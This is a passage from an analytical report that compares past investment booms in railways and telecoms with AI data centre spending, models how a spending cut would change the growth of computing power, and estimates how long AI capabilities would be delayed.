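Jato, a small company that sold fast internet connections wholesale, shows how this lending could stop. Lucent gave it a $50 million credit line to serve 14 markets. Jato then decided to expand to 50 markets, but Lucent would lend more only if Jato also raised money by selling shares. After the stock market fell in April 2000, Jato cancelled its share sale. It later ran out of cash and closed, and Lucent lost heavily, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent*. Lucent's support was weakest when Jato most needed it because further loans depended on the same investors everyone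 else was relying on.

A larger customer, the wireless internet provider Winstar, had a $2 billion financing deal with Lucent. Winstar went bankrupt and sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had broken part of the agreement and forced it into bankruptcy. Lucent denied this. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* notes that such deals usually required the borrower to reach milestones that the contracts often defined vaguely.

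Nortel then had trouble collecting from customers such as Leap Wireless, and both it and Lucent, the other big supplier, cut back their lending, according to IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model*. Lucent's new treasurer spent nine months dealing with a cash crisis, until she had restored the company's bank credit, Treasury & Risk (2002) reported.

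Lucent never regained its former size. Lazonick and March report that its revenue fell from $38.3 billion in its 1999 financial year to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its workforce from 153,000 to 29,800. It merged with its French rival Alcatel that December. Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009, though by then it had other problems, including an accounting scandal.

The damage to Lucent went beyond its loans. According to Tunguz's figures, its annual revenue was about $26 billion lower in 2002 than in 1999, a drop more than three times the total it had committed to lend. Some of the drop came from businesses Lucent had spun off, but much of it came from customers that stopped buying, including those that had never borrowed from Lucent.

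Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus is about 23% of its annualised revenue in the latest quarter, close to Lucent's 19%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Nvidia pays only if a tenant fails to, and the 23% excludes its investments in other customers. Nvidia has far more cash coming in than Lucent did, but a general slump would test its ability to keep its promises in the same way.

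### The three booms compared

| | British railways | American telecoms | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of GDP | 7–10% at the 1847 peak | About 1.2% in 2000 | About 2.3% in 2026 |
| Main source of money | Individuals paying for shares in instalments | Shares, bonds and supplier loans | Profits of large companies, with growing debt |
| What triggered the turn | Shares fell as calls mounted; costs and traffic later disappointed | Investors stopped funding companies without profits | Credit tightened for weaker firms in October 2026 |
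| Fall in investment | Well over half by the early 1850s | About half within roughly four years | None so far |
| Recovery | Next comparable boom in the 1860s | Stabilised in 2004, below the peak | – |
| Use of the technology | Network roughly tripled by the early 1850s | Traffic grew, but much fibre lay unused | Growing fast, with capacity reported as scarce |
| Life of the main assets | Decades | Decades | A few years for chips, decades for buildings |

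The AI share divides the four hyperscalers' expected spending by American GDP of about $32 trillion. It includes some spending abroad and some unrelated to AI, but leaves out neoclouds, SpaceX and Oracle. To match the railways' share of GDP, annual spending would have to reach at least $2.3 trillion. The four companies wouldn't reach that level by 2030 even if their spending grew by 30% a year.

AI investment is already about twice as large as the telecoms boom on the narrow measure, but it may still be smaller on a broader one. Klein's measure of American technology spending, which excludes software, is 1.2 percentage points of GDP above its earlier average. The rise in the dot-com boom was about 2 points, but that figure includes software. According to Schroeder, the Federal Reserve said in November that the present cycle may soon surpass the telecoms one.

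### What a bust would leave behind

A railway that was half empty in 1850 could carry more passengers in 1860 on much the same track, but idle chips would lose most of their value in ten years. About three-quarters of the $740 billion goes on equipment, so roughly $555 billion of equipment bought in one year could be obsolete within about five years. What the remaining $185 billion buys would last much longer.

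Even some of the long-lived assets could be in the wrong place. In the speech that Richter excerpts, Barr said that extra power lines and substations will be useful in some areas whatever happens to AI, but that in others they may go unused for years, as some dark fibre did.

The loss would be smaller than it looks if chips keep improving. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, as the figures for leading clusters suggested, then replacing $7.5 billion of chips after five years with equally powerful ones would cost only about $2 billion. A bust would also leave behind trained models and research methods, which don't wear out, though competitors may develop better ones. But someone would still have to spend the $2 billion, whereas a railway company could reopen an unused line for little more than its running costs.

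The short life of AI chips also has an advantage, because it clears a glut faster. Suppose the industry has 30% more chips than customers want and a fifth of them wear out each year. The surplus would disappear in a little over a year, even with no growth in demand. In practice it would take longer, because most AI chips are new. Surplus fibre can hold down new investment for much longer, since it hardly wears out.

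*The AI investment race* estimates that competition leads AI firms to invest about 50% more than would be efficient. In a glut, companies forced to sell AI hardware would push down its price because it has few other uses, and companies with more debt would lose more. These results come from a model and depend on its assumption that a few winners will take most of the revenue.

### Richer buyers and scarcer capacity

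The most reassuring difference is that companies like Microsoft can pay for many data centres from their existing businesses, whereas a new phone company in 2000 had to keep persuading investors to fund it. According to 樊, the Fed said in its November report that strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need for debt, at least until this year.

That qualification matters because three of the four now spend more than their operations bring in. The companies' leases and purchase contracts commit them to future payments, a little like the calls on railway shareholders, so spending could hold up for a year or two after confidence has gone, as it did in the 1840s. Neoclouds look more like Jato because a failed bond sale can stop their next project almost at once.

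AI chips are also scarce enough that customers are competing for old ones, whereas telecoms companies in 2000 were laying fibre that nobody needed yet. But telecoms equipment makers saw strong demand as well, and they were financing some of it themselves. Lucent's sales grew quickly while many of its customers had hardly any revenue.

It is therefore better to compare spending with what the final customers pay. By this measure, Anthropic, whose revenue nearly covers its operating costs, does much better than most telecoms start-ups would have. OpenAI, which still relies on investors for more than half of its spending, looks more like those start-ups.

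A technical advance could also end the scarcity. In telecoms, better optical equipment let each strand of fibre carry far more traffic, so companies needed fewer strands than they had laid. If AI developers found a way to answer questions with a tenth of the computation, they would need fewer chips for the same work. But cheaper answers might also attract so many new users that developers would need more chips overall.

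### What two cases can establish

We can't estimate how likely a fall in AI spending is from these two cases, because both are famous for ending badly. If five of 20 great investment booms had ended in a collapse, someone who studied only two of those five would find a failure rate of 100% instead of the true 25%.

Longer lists of booms have the same problem. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the BIS annual report as saying that the earlier booms it compares with AI ended in falling investment and recessions. Aldasoro and colleagues look at a wider group of booms, including mining in Australia and commercial property in Japan. After those booms ended, GDP growth was more than one percentage point lower on average. This average is useful for estimating the damage from a bust, but it covers only booms that had ended.

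The largest slowdown in that group followed the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP. The Australian and Japanese booms were more than five times as large as AI investment was in mid-2025. This is some evidence against using a boom's size alone to predict the slowdown, although *The AI investment race* finds that larger booms end in deeper busts, all else equal.

Britain also had a large investment boom that paid off. In the 1830s, investors put about £70 million into railways, which *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) compares to about $2 trillion in the United States when it was written. Share prices collapsed early on, and several well-known economists later treated the collapse as the final outcome. But companies kept building, and by 1843 and 1844 the investors were earning more than they would have on government bonds.

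That success helped cause the disaster that followed. Investors in the 1840s remembered that railway shares had crashed and recovered before, and they expected new lines to be just as profitable. The argument that AI shares have always recovered from earlier scares has the same weakness, because the next data centres may earn less than the first ones.

The two cases are more useful for judging evidence about whether investment will fall. Railway investment peaked about two years after share prices did, so the hyperscalers' decision to keep their plans in late 2026 is weak evidence about spending in 2028. Telecoms investment halved while internet use was still growing, so AI spending could also fall while AI use rises.

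## How would a fall in spending change the growth of computing power?

A fall in AI spending would slow the growth of computing power but probably wouldn't stop it. Each year's spending adds new chips to those already in service, so total computing power shrinks only if companies retire more than they add. Britain's railway network kept growing after investment peaked in 1847 for the same reason.

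### A model of the compute stock

Two equations are enough for a rough estimate:

computing power added in a year = spending × performance per dollar

compute stock = computing power added over the past L years

L is the number of years a chip stays in service. The model assumes that chips make up a constant share of spending and enter service in the year they are bought.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Without that adjustment the figure is 45%, which is better to combine with companies' reported spending. If spending grows by 80% a year, the computing power that companies add grows by a factor of 1.8 × 1.45, or about 2.6. That is close to the actual growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, which is 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*,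 a dashboard updated in November 2026.

Suppose this boom has gone on for years and companies then halve their spending and keep it there. The table sets both spending and the computing power added at 100 in the last year of the boom (year 0) and assumes chips last five years. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Year | Spending | Computing power added | Computing power retired | Stock at year end | Growth of stock |
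|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 161 | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 50 | 73 | 2 | 231 | 1.44 times |
| 2 | 50 | 105 | 6 | 331 | 1.43 times |
| 3 | 50 | 152 | 15 | 468 | 1.42 times |
| 4 | 50 | 221 | 38 | 651 | 1.39 times |
| 5 | 50 | 320 | 100 | 872 | 1.34 times |

By year 2, companies are adding more computing power than they did at the peak of the boom, for half the money. After three years the stock has nearly tripled. If spending had kept growing by 80% a year, the stock would have reached about 2,860, six times as much as after the halving. But the four hyperscalers could hardly finance that growth beyond 2027, so 30% a year is a fairer comparison. At that rate the stock would have reached about 1,350, three times as much as after the halving.

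The next table shows how the result depends on the size of the cut and the life of the chips.

| Spending after year 0 | Life of chips | Growth of stock in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 30% a year | 5 years | 2.16 times | 2.01 | 1.94 |
| Stays flat | 5 years | 1.89 | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| Falls 16% a year | 5 years | 1.74 | 1.51 | 1.39 |
| Halves at once | 5 years | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
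| Halves at once | 3 years | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| Falls 80% at once | 5 years | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Falls 80% at once | 3 years | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.77 |

An immediate halving is a severe test, since American telecoms investment took up to four years to fall by half, a drop of about 16% a year. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). But a cut by one company would have a much smaller effect than a halving of the total. If Meta halved its spending and the other three hyperscalers changed nothing, the four companies' total would fall by about 10%.

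Forecasters more often expect AI spending to grow more slowly than to fall, and slower spending growth would also slow the growth of the stock of computing power. J.P. Morgan expects AI capital expenditure to almost double to nearly $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then grow much more slowly from 2028, according to CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test*. In the model, if spending growth drops from 80% to 30%, the stock's growth falls from 161% to 116% in the first year.

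Total computing power would keep growing in year 1 even if spending fell sharply, because most of it comes from new chips. Chips bought in year 0 provide 62% of that year's total, while chips due to retire the next year provide just over 1%. For the total to shrink in year 1, spending would have to fall by more than 98% if chips last five years, or by about 90% if they last three.

The stock of computing power could shrink later, when the large number of chips bought during the boom wear out. If chips last three years and spending is cut by 80%, the stock falls by 23% in year 3. In practice, owners would probably keep many of the old chips running, because they would have few new ones to replace them.

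### How reliable is the 45%?

Performance per dollar has improved in bursts. Epoch found that it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. If spending halved during another period of 6% improvement, the stock of computing power would grow by 32% in the first year, compared with 61% if spending halved just as a much better chip arrived.

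The estimate also uses the chips' advertised top speed and leaves out the cost of the servers around them. Performance per dollar improved by only about 30% a year for the clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that rate, if spending halved, the stock would grow by 36% in the first year instead of 44%.

How much computing power a reduced budget adds also depends on the type of chip. At the end of 2025, a dollar that Google spent on its own TPU v6e chips bought about two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Part of the gap is because Epoch counts Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. Avoiding that profit is still a real saving for Google, so it could add more computing power than Nvidia's customers on the same reduced budget.

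### How long before a lab notices?

When a company cuts its spending plans, many of its chips are already in warehouses or on order. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go into service, and about 12 million if they take six. If all sales had stopped at the end of 2025, the computing power in use would still have grown by 25% to 67% as the remaining chips went into service.

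Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of six weeks to six months between the sale of an AI chip and its operation. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year. Buyers also order chips in advance, but they seldom publish how late they can cancel. If they can't cancel orders due for delivery within six to nine months, a cut in planned spending would start to reduce the amount of new computing power coming online after about eight to 15 months.

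Cancelling a data centre takes longer to have an effect. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch's dashboard. If a hyperscaler cancels one before construction begins, the lab that would have used it loses no computing power for about two years.

If plans halve at the start of year 1 but these delays keep deliveries going as before for 12 months, the stock in the model reaches about 860 at the end of year 3 instead of 468. Reported capital expenditure would also keep rising during those 12 months, so the cut would be hard to detect early from either the accounts or the number of working chips.

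A recovery would be slow for the same reasons. If companies start no new buildings in 2027 and return to their old plans in 2028, they will have few new buildings to fill in 2029, however much money they have by then.

The effect on computing power also depends on what a company cuts. Suppose it spends $75 billion on chips and $25 billion on buildings, then halves the total. If it has to finish the buildings, it has only $25 billion left for chips, a cut of two-thirds. If it stops building altogether, it can still buy $50 billion of chips, a cut of one-third. In the model, the stock grows by 29% in the first year if the company finishes the buildings and by 59% if it stops building. But it can't put off building forever, because it eventually runs out of places to put the chips.

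Contracts protect existing customers for even longer. OpenAI rents mostly on long-term contracts, so it keeps its chips for several years. A hyperscaler short of money would probably deliver the capacity it had already promised and cut what it had hoped to rent to new customers.

But a spending cut could affect some labs within months. A lab that relies on short-term deals, as Anthropic partly does, could lose that capacity when the deals expire. A neocloud that fails to get its next loan may be unable to pay for chips it was about to install. For most capacity, a reasonable estimate of the delay is about a year, ranging from a few months for these weaker arrangements to two years for buildings not yet started. The biggest uncertainty is how late buyers can cancel their orders.

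Construction problems can reduce computing power even without a cut in spending. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, partly because of delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). If filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, those data centres could provide as much computing power as about seven million H100s, roughly half of what was running worldwide at the end of 2025.

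### What labs use their compute for

A lab divides its compute between serving customers, running experiments and training the models it releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with around $2 billion going to serving customers and $5 billion to research and development (R&D). Only about $500 million of the R&D spending paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to running experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

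These figures are rough. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch also had to guess that OpenAI was spreading some research costs over two years.

Other companies show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same estimate for two Chinese developers, using their share-sale documents. Final runs accounted for about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. They probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

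OpenAI has since devoted a larger share of its compute to serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and customers in 2025.

Because of this division, R&D could lose compute even while a lab's total grows. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for customers and 50 for R&D. After a downturn, its total grows by 44% to 144, but its customers' needs double to 100. If the lab serves them all, it has 44 units left for R&D, 12% less than before. A lab that needs revenue would find it hard to turn those customers away, although it could raise prices or offer them smaller models.

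### Why the largest training run can follow a different path

The size of a training run depends on how many chips a lab uses, how fast they work and how long the run lasts. Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch's dashboard. The total stock of computing power has grown more slowly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Labs made up the difference by using a larger share of the available chips for each run and training for longer.

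In a downturn, labs could keep expanding their largest training runs faster than their fleets of chips for a while. If a lab's fleet grew by 44%, but the lab doubled the share of its chips used for its largest run and trained for 120 days instead of 90, that run would use 3.8 times as much computing power as before.

If spending fell, an AI company could still train larger models by using more of its existing chips for a single run. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Around 170,000 H100s could do that in 100 days at 35% of their top speed. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could in principle have done a run ten times larger in the same time without buying more chips. That would have left no chips for customers or experiments, and OpenAI's chips are spread over many sites, which makes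 it harder to use them all for one run.

A lab could not sustain the growth of its final training runs for long by giving them a larger share of its compute. Suppose a lab uses 5 of its 100 units for final training runs and increases that amount fivefold every year, while its total grows to 144 units in the first year and 206 in the second. In the first year, final runs take 25 units and leave 119 for everything else, up from 95. In the second year, they take 125 and leave only 81. The lab could therefore maintain the fivefold trend for a year without cutting other uses, but in the second year it would have to take compute from its customers or its experiments.

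Training runs can also grow more slowly than the stock of computing power, or even shrink. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its annual spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

The reason is post-training, the stage in which a lab refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. In Epoch's rough illustration, a lab might once have spent $200 million on the first stage and $2 million on post-training. Newer methods that teach models to reason made the same $2 million so effective that the lab could spend only $20 million on the first stage and get the same performance. OpenAI could have used the new methods on a larger model, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments.

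According to Epoch, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If compute had grown fivefold a year, they would have used more than 50 times as much. The models with the most training compute were often not the best ones, so the fivefold trend is a poor guide to how much training compute the leading labs need. Epoch expected training runs to grow quickly again once post-training became a large part of the total cost.

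### Labs with rich parents and labs that must raise money

A downturn would affect labs differently depending on who pays for their chips. The table shows Epoch's estimates of the compute the five largest labs were using at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents.

| Lab | Compute | 90% range | Source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from cloud companies |
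| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Allocated by Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Allocated by Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's own data centres |

Together, these labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest served cloud customers, advertising systems and other developers. A lab with money could therefore rent chips that others were using and increase its compute faster than the world total grew. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of that total. If the total grew by 44% while their share rose from 20% to 30%, their compute would more than double.

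OpenAI would have trouble doing this if investors lost confidence. It is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites The Information. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, but its projections suggest that money could run out in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

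That timetable depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would use up about $75 billion that year. That would leave almost nothing of the $122 billion by the end of 2027, assuming OpenAI had received all of it. Long before then, it would have to sign fewer contracts for new capacity. It is trying to raise more, but the terms have worsened. Denar.mk's Macedonian report *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* says OpenAI now seeks $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, after earlier hoping for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

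Anthropic rents its compute too, but it has over $200 billion in cash and nearly covers its operating costs. A financing freeze would hurt it much less in the first year or two, and might let it rent capacity that weaker labs give up. It would be more vulnerable to a fall in sales, because its take-or-pay contracts require it to pay for compute even if it doesn't use it.

Google DeepMind doesn't have to persuade outside investors to fund it, and Google could move chips to it from other work. Google had around four million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used about 1.6 million. If a slump left a fifth of the remaining 2.4 million idle, Google could increase DeepMind's compute by 30% without buying more chips. The same would apply to Meta, whose advertising and recommendation systems also use large numbers of chips.

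A rich parent company only partly protects an AI lab, since Alphabet and Meta now spend more than their operations bring in. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that the cost of insuring Alphabet's and SpaceX's debt against default reached a record in late November. If a recession reduced advertising sales, Alphabet and Meta might cut their labs' budgets to protect their main business, while a lab with long rental contracts might keep its chips.

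If a lab did run out of money, the chips it used would still exist, and their owner would look for another company to rent them. Finding one can be quick. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

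## How much later would AI capabilities arrive?

If growth in training compute slowed sharply and permanently, a capability that AI developers would otherwise reach in three years might take five to nine years. If the slowdown lasted only two years, the same capability might take about four years. Both estimates depend on how well improved methods can make up for the missing compute, and researchers disagree about that.

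### How fast AI is improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each AI model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and look for the values that best fit the known results under this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how quickly scores on that test rise as models improve. A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Because many models share at least some tests, the method can compare two models that have no tests in common.

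The published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 167. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year.

METR's time horizons show a similar rise. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 at tasks that take 214 minutes. By May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Several 2026 estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, put the recent doubling time at around four months.

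Capability scores and time horizons agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. On their original scale, the best models gain 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to time horizons becoming 7.6 times as long each year, or doubling about every four months.

However, both measures are based on tests, and the tests behind the index cover mathematics and reasoning more than other skills. A single score also hides differences between models. Claude models, for example, do better at coding than their overall score predicts and worse on a test that uses images. Scores can rise, too, because a model uses more computation on each answer.

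### A rough formula for the delay

Halving the operations needed to reach a given capability helps as much as doubling the chips, so forecasters often multiply training compute by efficiency to get "effective compute". In the index data, capability rises by roughly the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. A simple way to project a milestone is therefore to assume it arrives once effective compute has grown by some fixed factor.

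Let c be the yearly growth of training compute and a the yearly growth of efficiency, both in powers of ten, and let c′ and a′ be the same rates after a slowdown. A milestone that is T years away at the old rates then arrives after:

T × (c + a) / (c′ + a′)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so c is 0.70. A common estimate is that efficiency improves threefold a year, so a is 0.48. At these rates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 3,400-fold in three years.

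Suppose growth in training compute then slows to 1.4-fold a year, roughly how fast the compute stock grew in the earlier model after spending halved. If efficiency still triples every year, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year and takes 5.7 years to grow 3,400-fold. If efficiency growth also halves on a logarithmic scale, to 1.7-fold a year, the same growth in effective compute takes 9.2 years.

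The table shows how long a three-year milestone would take under other assumptions. In the last column, efficiency gains slow by the same proportion as compute growth.

| New yearly growth of training compute | Efficiency gains continue | Efficiency gains halve | Efficiency gains slow in step with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 years | 6.5 years | 7.0 years |
| 1.4 times | 5.7 years | 9.2 years | 14.3 years |
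| None | 7.4 years | 14.8 years | Never |

If growth in effective compute slowed, the remaining wait for a given capability would be multiplied by the ratio of the old logarithmic growth rate to the new one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and calls this estimate conservative. Halving the logarithmic rate would double the wait, whether growth had been tenfold or 15-fold a year.

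These results are illustrations rather than forecasts. The formula doesn't account for the fact that labs could shift chips to their largest training runs or use more computation on each answer. It also assumes that reaching a milestone takes a certain amount of effective compute, but some capabilities may need a new idea that no amount of scaling would supply.

In the formula, the slowdown also starts immediately, but chips already on order would probably keep growth going for about a year. Including that year shortens the 5.7-year wait to 4.8 years and the 9.2-year wait to 7.1 years.

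Finally, the formula assumes that growth never recovers. If effective compute grew 4.2-fold a year for two years and then returned to 15-fold, the three-year milestone would arrive after 3.9 years. If efficiency gains also halved during those two years, it would arrive after 4.3 years. Later milestones would be delayed by the same amount, roughly a year. A brief but severe fall in spending could therefore delay capabilities less than a mild slowdown that lasts a decade.

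### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient run from about threefold a year to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only the first and usually largest stage of training. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that paper used data on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. An earlier study of image recognition found a halving time of nine months.

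Ho and colleagues instead estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, but the results differed so much between Llama families that the range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives the highest figures. It tracks the least compute that any developer has needed to reach a given score, and finds that this fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. For example, a Qwen3 model outperformed a Qwen2.5 model that was released seven and a half months earlier and trained with ten times as much compute. The post's overall estimate is a 20-fold reduction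 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

This estimate describes how fast other developers catch up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer catching up can train a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation), but the leading lab has no better model to copy. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests. The 20-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the leading labs would cope with fewer chips.

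Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The next table applies the delay formula to each central estimate, assuming that growth in training compute slows from 5 times a year to 1.4 times.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Yearly gain | Wait for a three-year milestone if gains continue | Wait if gains halve |
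|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 5.7 years | 9.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.8 years | 8.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 4.4 years | 7.9 years |
| MIRI (catching up) | 20 times | 4.1 years | 7.5 years |

The choice of rate changes the estimated delay by less than two years in either column, but halving the rate adds more than three years in every row. Knowing whether a compute slowdown would also slow efficiency gains is therefore more useful for estimating the delay than knowing exactly how fast those gains are now.

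### Do better methods need more chips?

The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is the best-known method that saves more compute on large training runs than on small ones. It replaced an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, an LSTM would need about 350 times as much.

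In the same analysis, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88% of the efficiency gains that could be reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both help more at larger scale. The smaller improvements the researchers tested raised efficiency less than tenfold in total. If 88% of future gains also depended on scale and slowed in step with compute, a milestone otherwise three years away would take about 12 years with compute growing 1.4 times a year.

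The 88% figure is far from settled. Epoch AI points out that it extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger than the biggest ones tested. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also estimated the transformer's gain at only sevenfold, about a fifth of all progress over nine years, rather than 350-fold.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports similar results from separate experiments. Three improvements that work at any scale made a small version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient when combined. According to his team's review of earlier research, improvements that need scale can increase efficiency 10 to 50 times or more. If he is right, labs with little compute would struggle both to find and to use the most valuable improvements.

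Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer organisations can afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can afford. In a downturn, that reply partly supports Davidson, because a lab whose fleet of chips grows by 40% a year instead of several-fold can still run plenty of experiments with hundreds of chips, unless it needs those chips to serve customers.

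*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute has driven most progress at the frontier. Frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period the paper covers, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about four-fifths of the combined growth. But the paper also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Less efficient labs could therefore improve considerably without more chips by learning their rivals' methods, though this would help them catch up more than it would advance the frontier.

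Better training data is the main reason to expect progress to continue with fewer chips. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered text from the web. They now select it carefully, add text written by other models and pay for practice environments where models learn tasks by trial and error. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale. It also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on a test of general knowledge than GPT-3, a 2020 model trained with the same amount of compute. The comparison suggests that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year.

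DeepSeek-V3 is harder to interpret. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips, so this shows that scarcity doesn't have to stop a capable team. But Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale. Developers might not have come up with them if nobody could have afforded large runs.

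Past data can also suggest what would happen if compute stopped growing altogether. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 when compute grows too. A milestone three years away at the faster rate would then take about 5.6 years. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year gives 3.3 to 16.5 years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that compute and software each contributed half of recent progress, which would imply six years for the same milestone.

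All these calculations use efficiency gains measured while compute was growing quickly, which is a weakness because the gains may have depended partly on that growth. If they did, they would shrink when compute stopped growing, by an amount we can't estimate from the historical data. Efficiency gains would probably slow in a downturn, since labs would have fewer chips for experiments and smaller training runs in which to apply the results. But they probably wouldn't slow as much as compute growth, because labs could keep working on data and adopting existing methods. The 5.7-year and 14.3-year waits are therefore better treated as the ends of a range than as equally likely outcomes.

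### What researchers have projected

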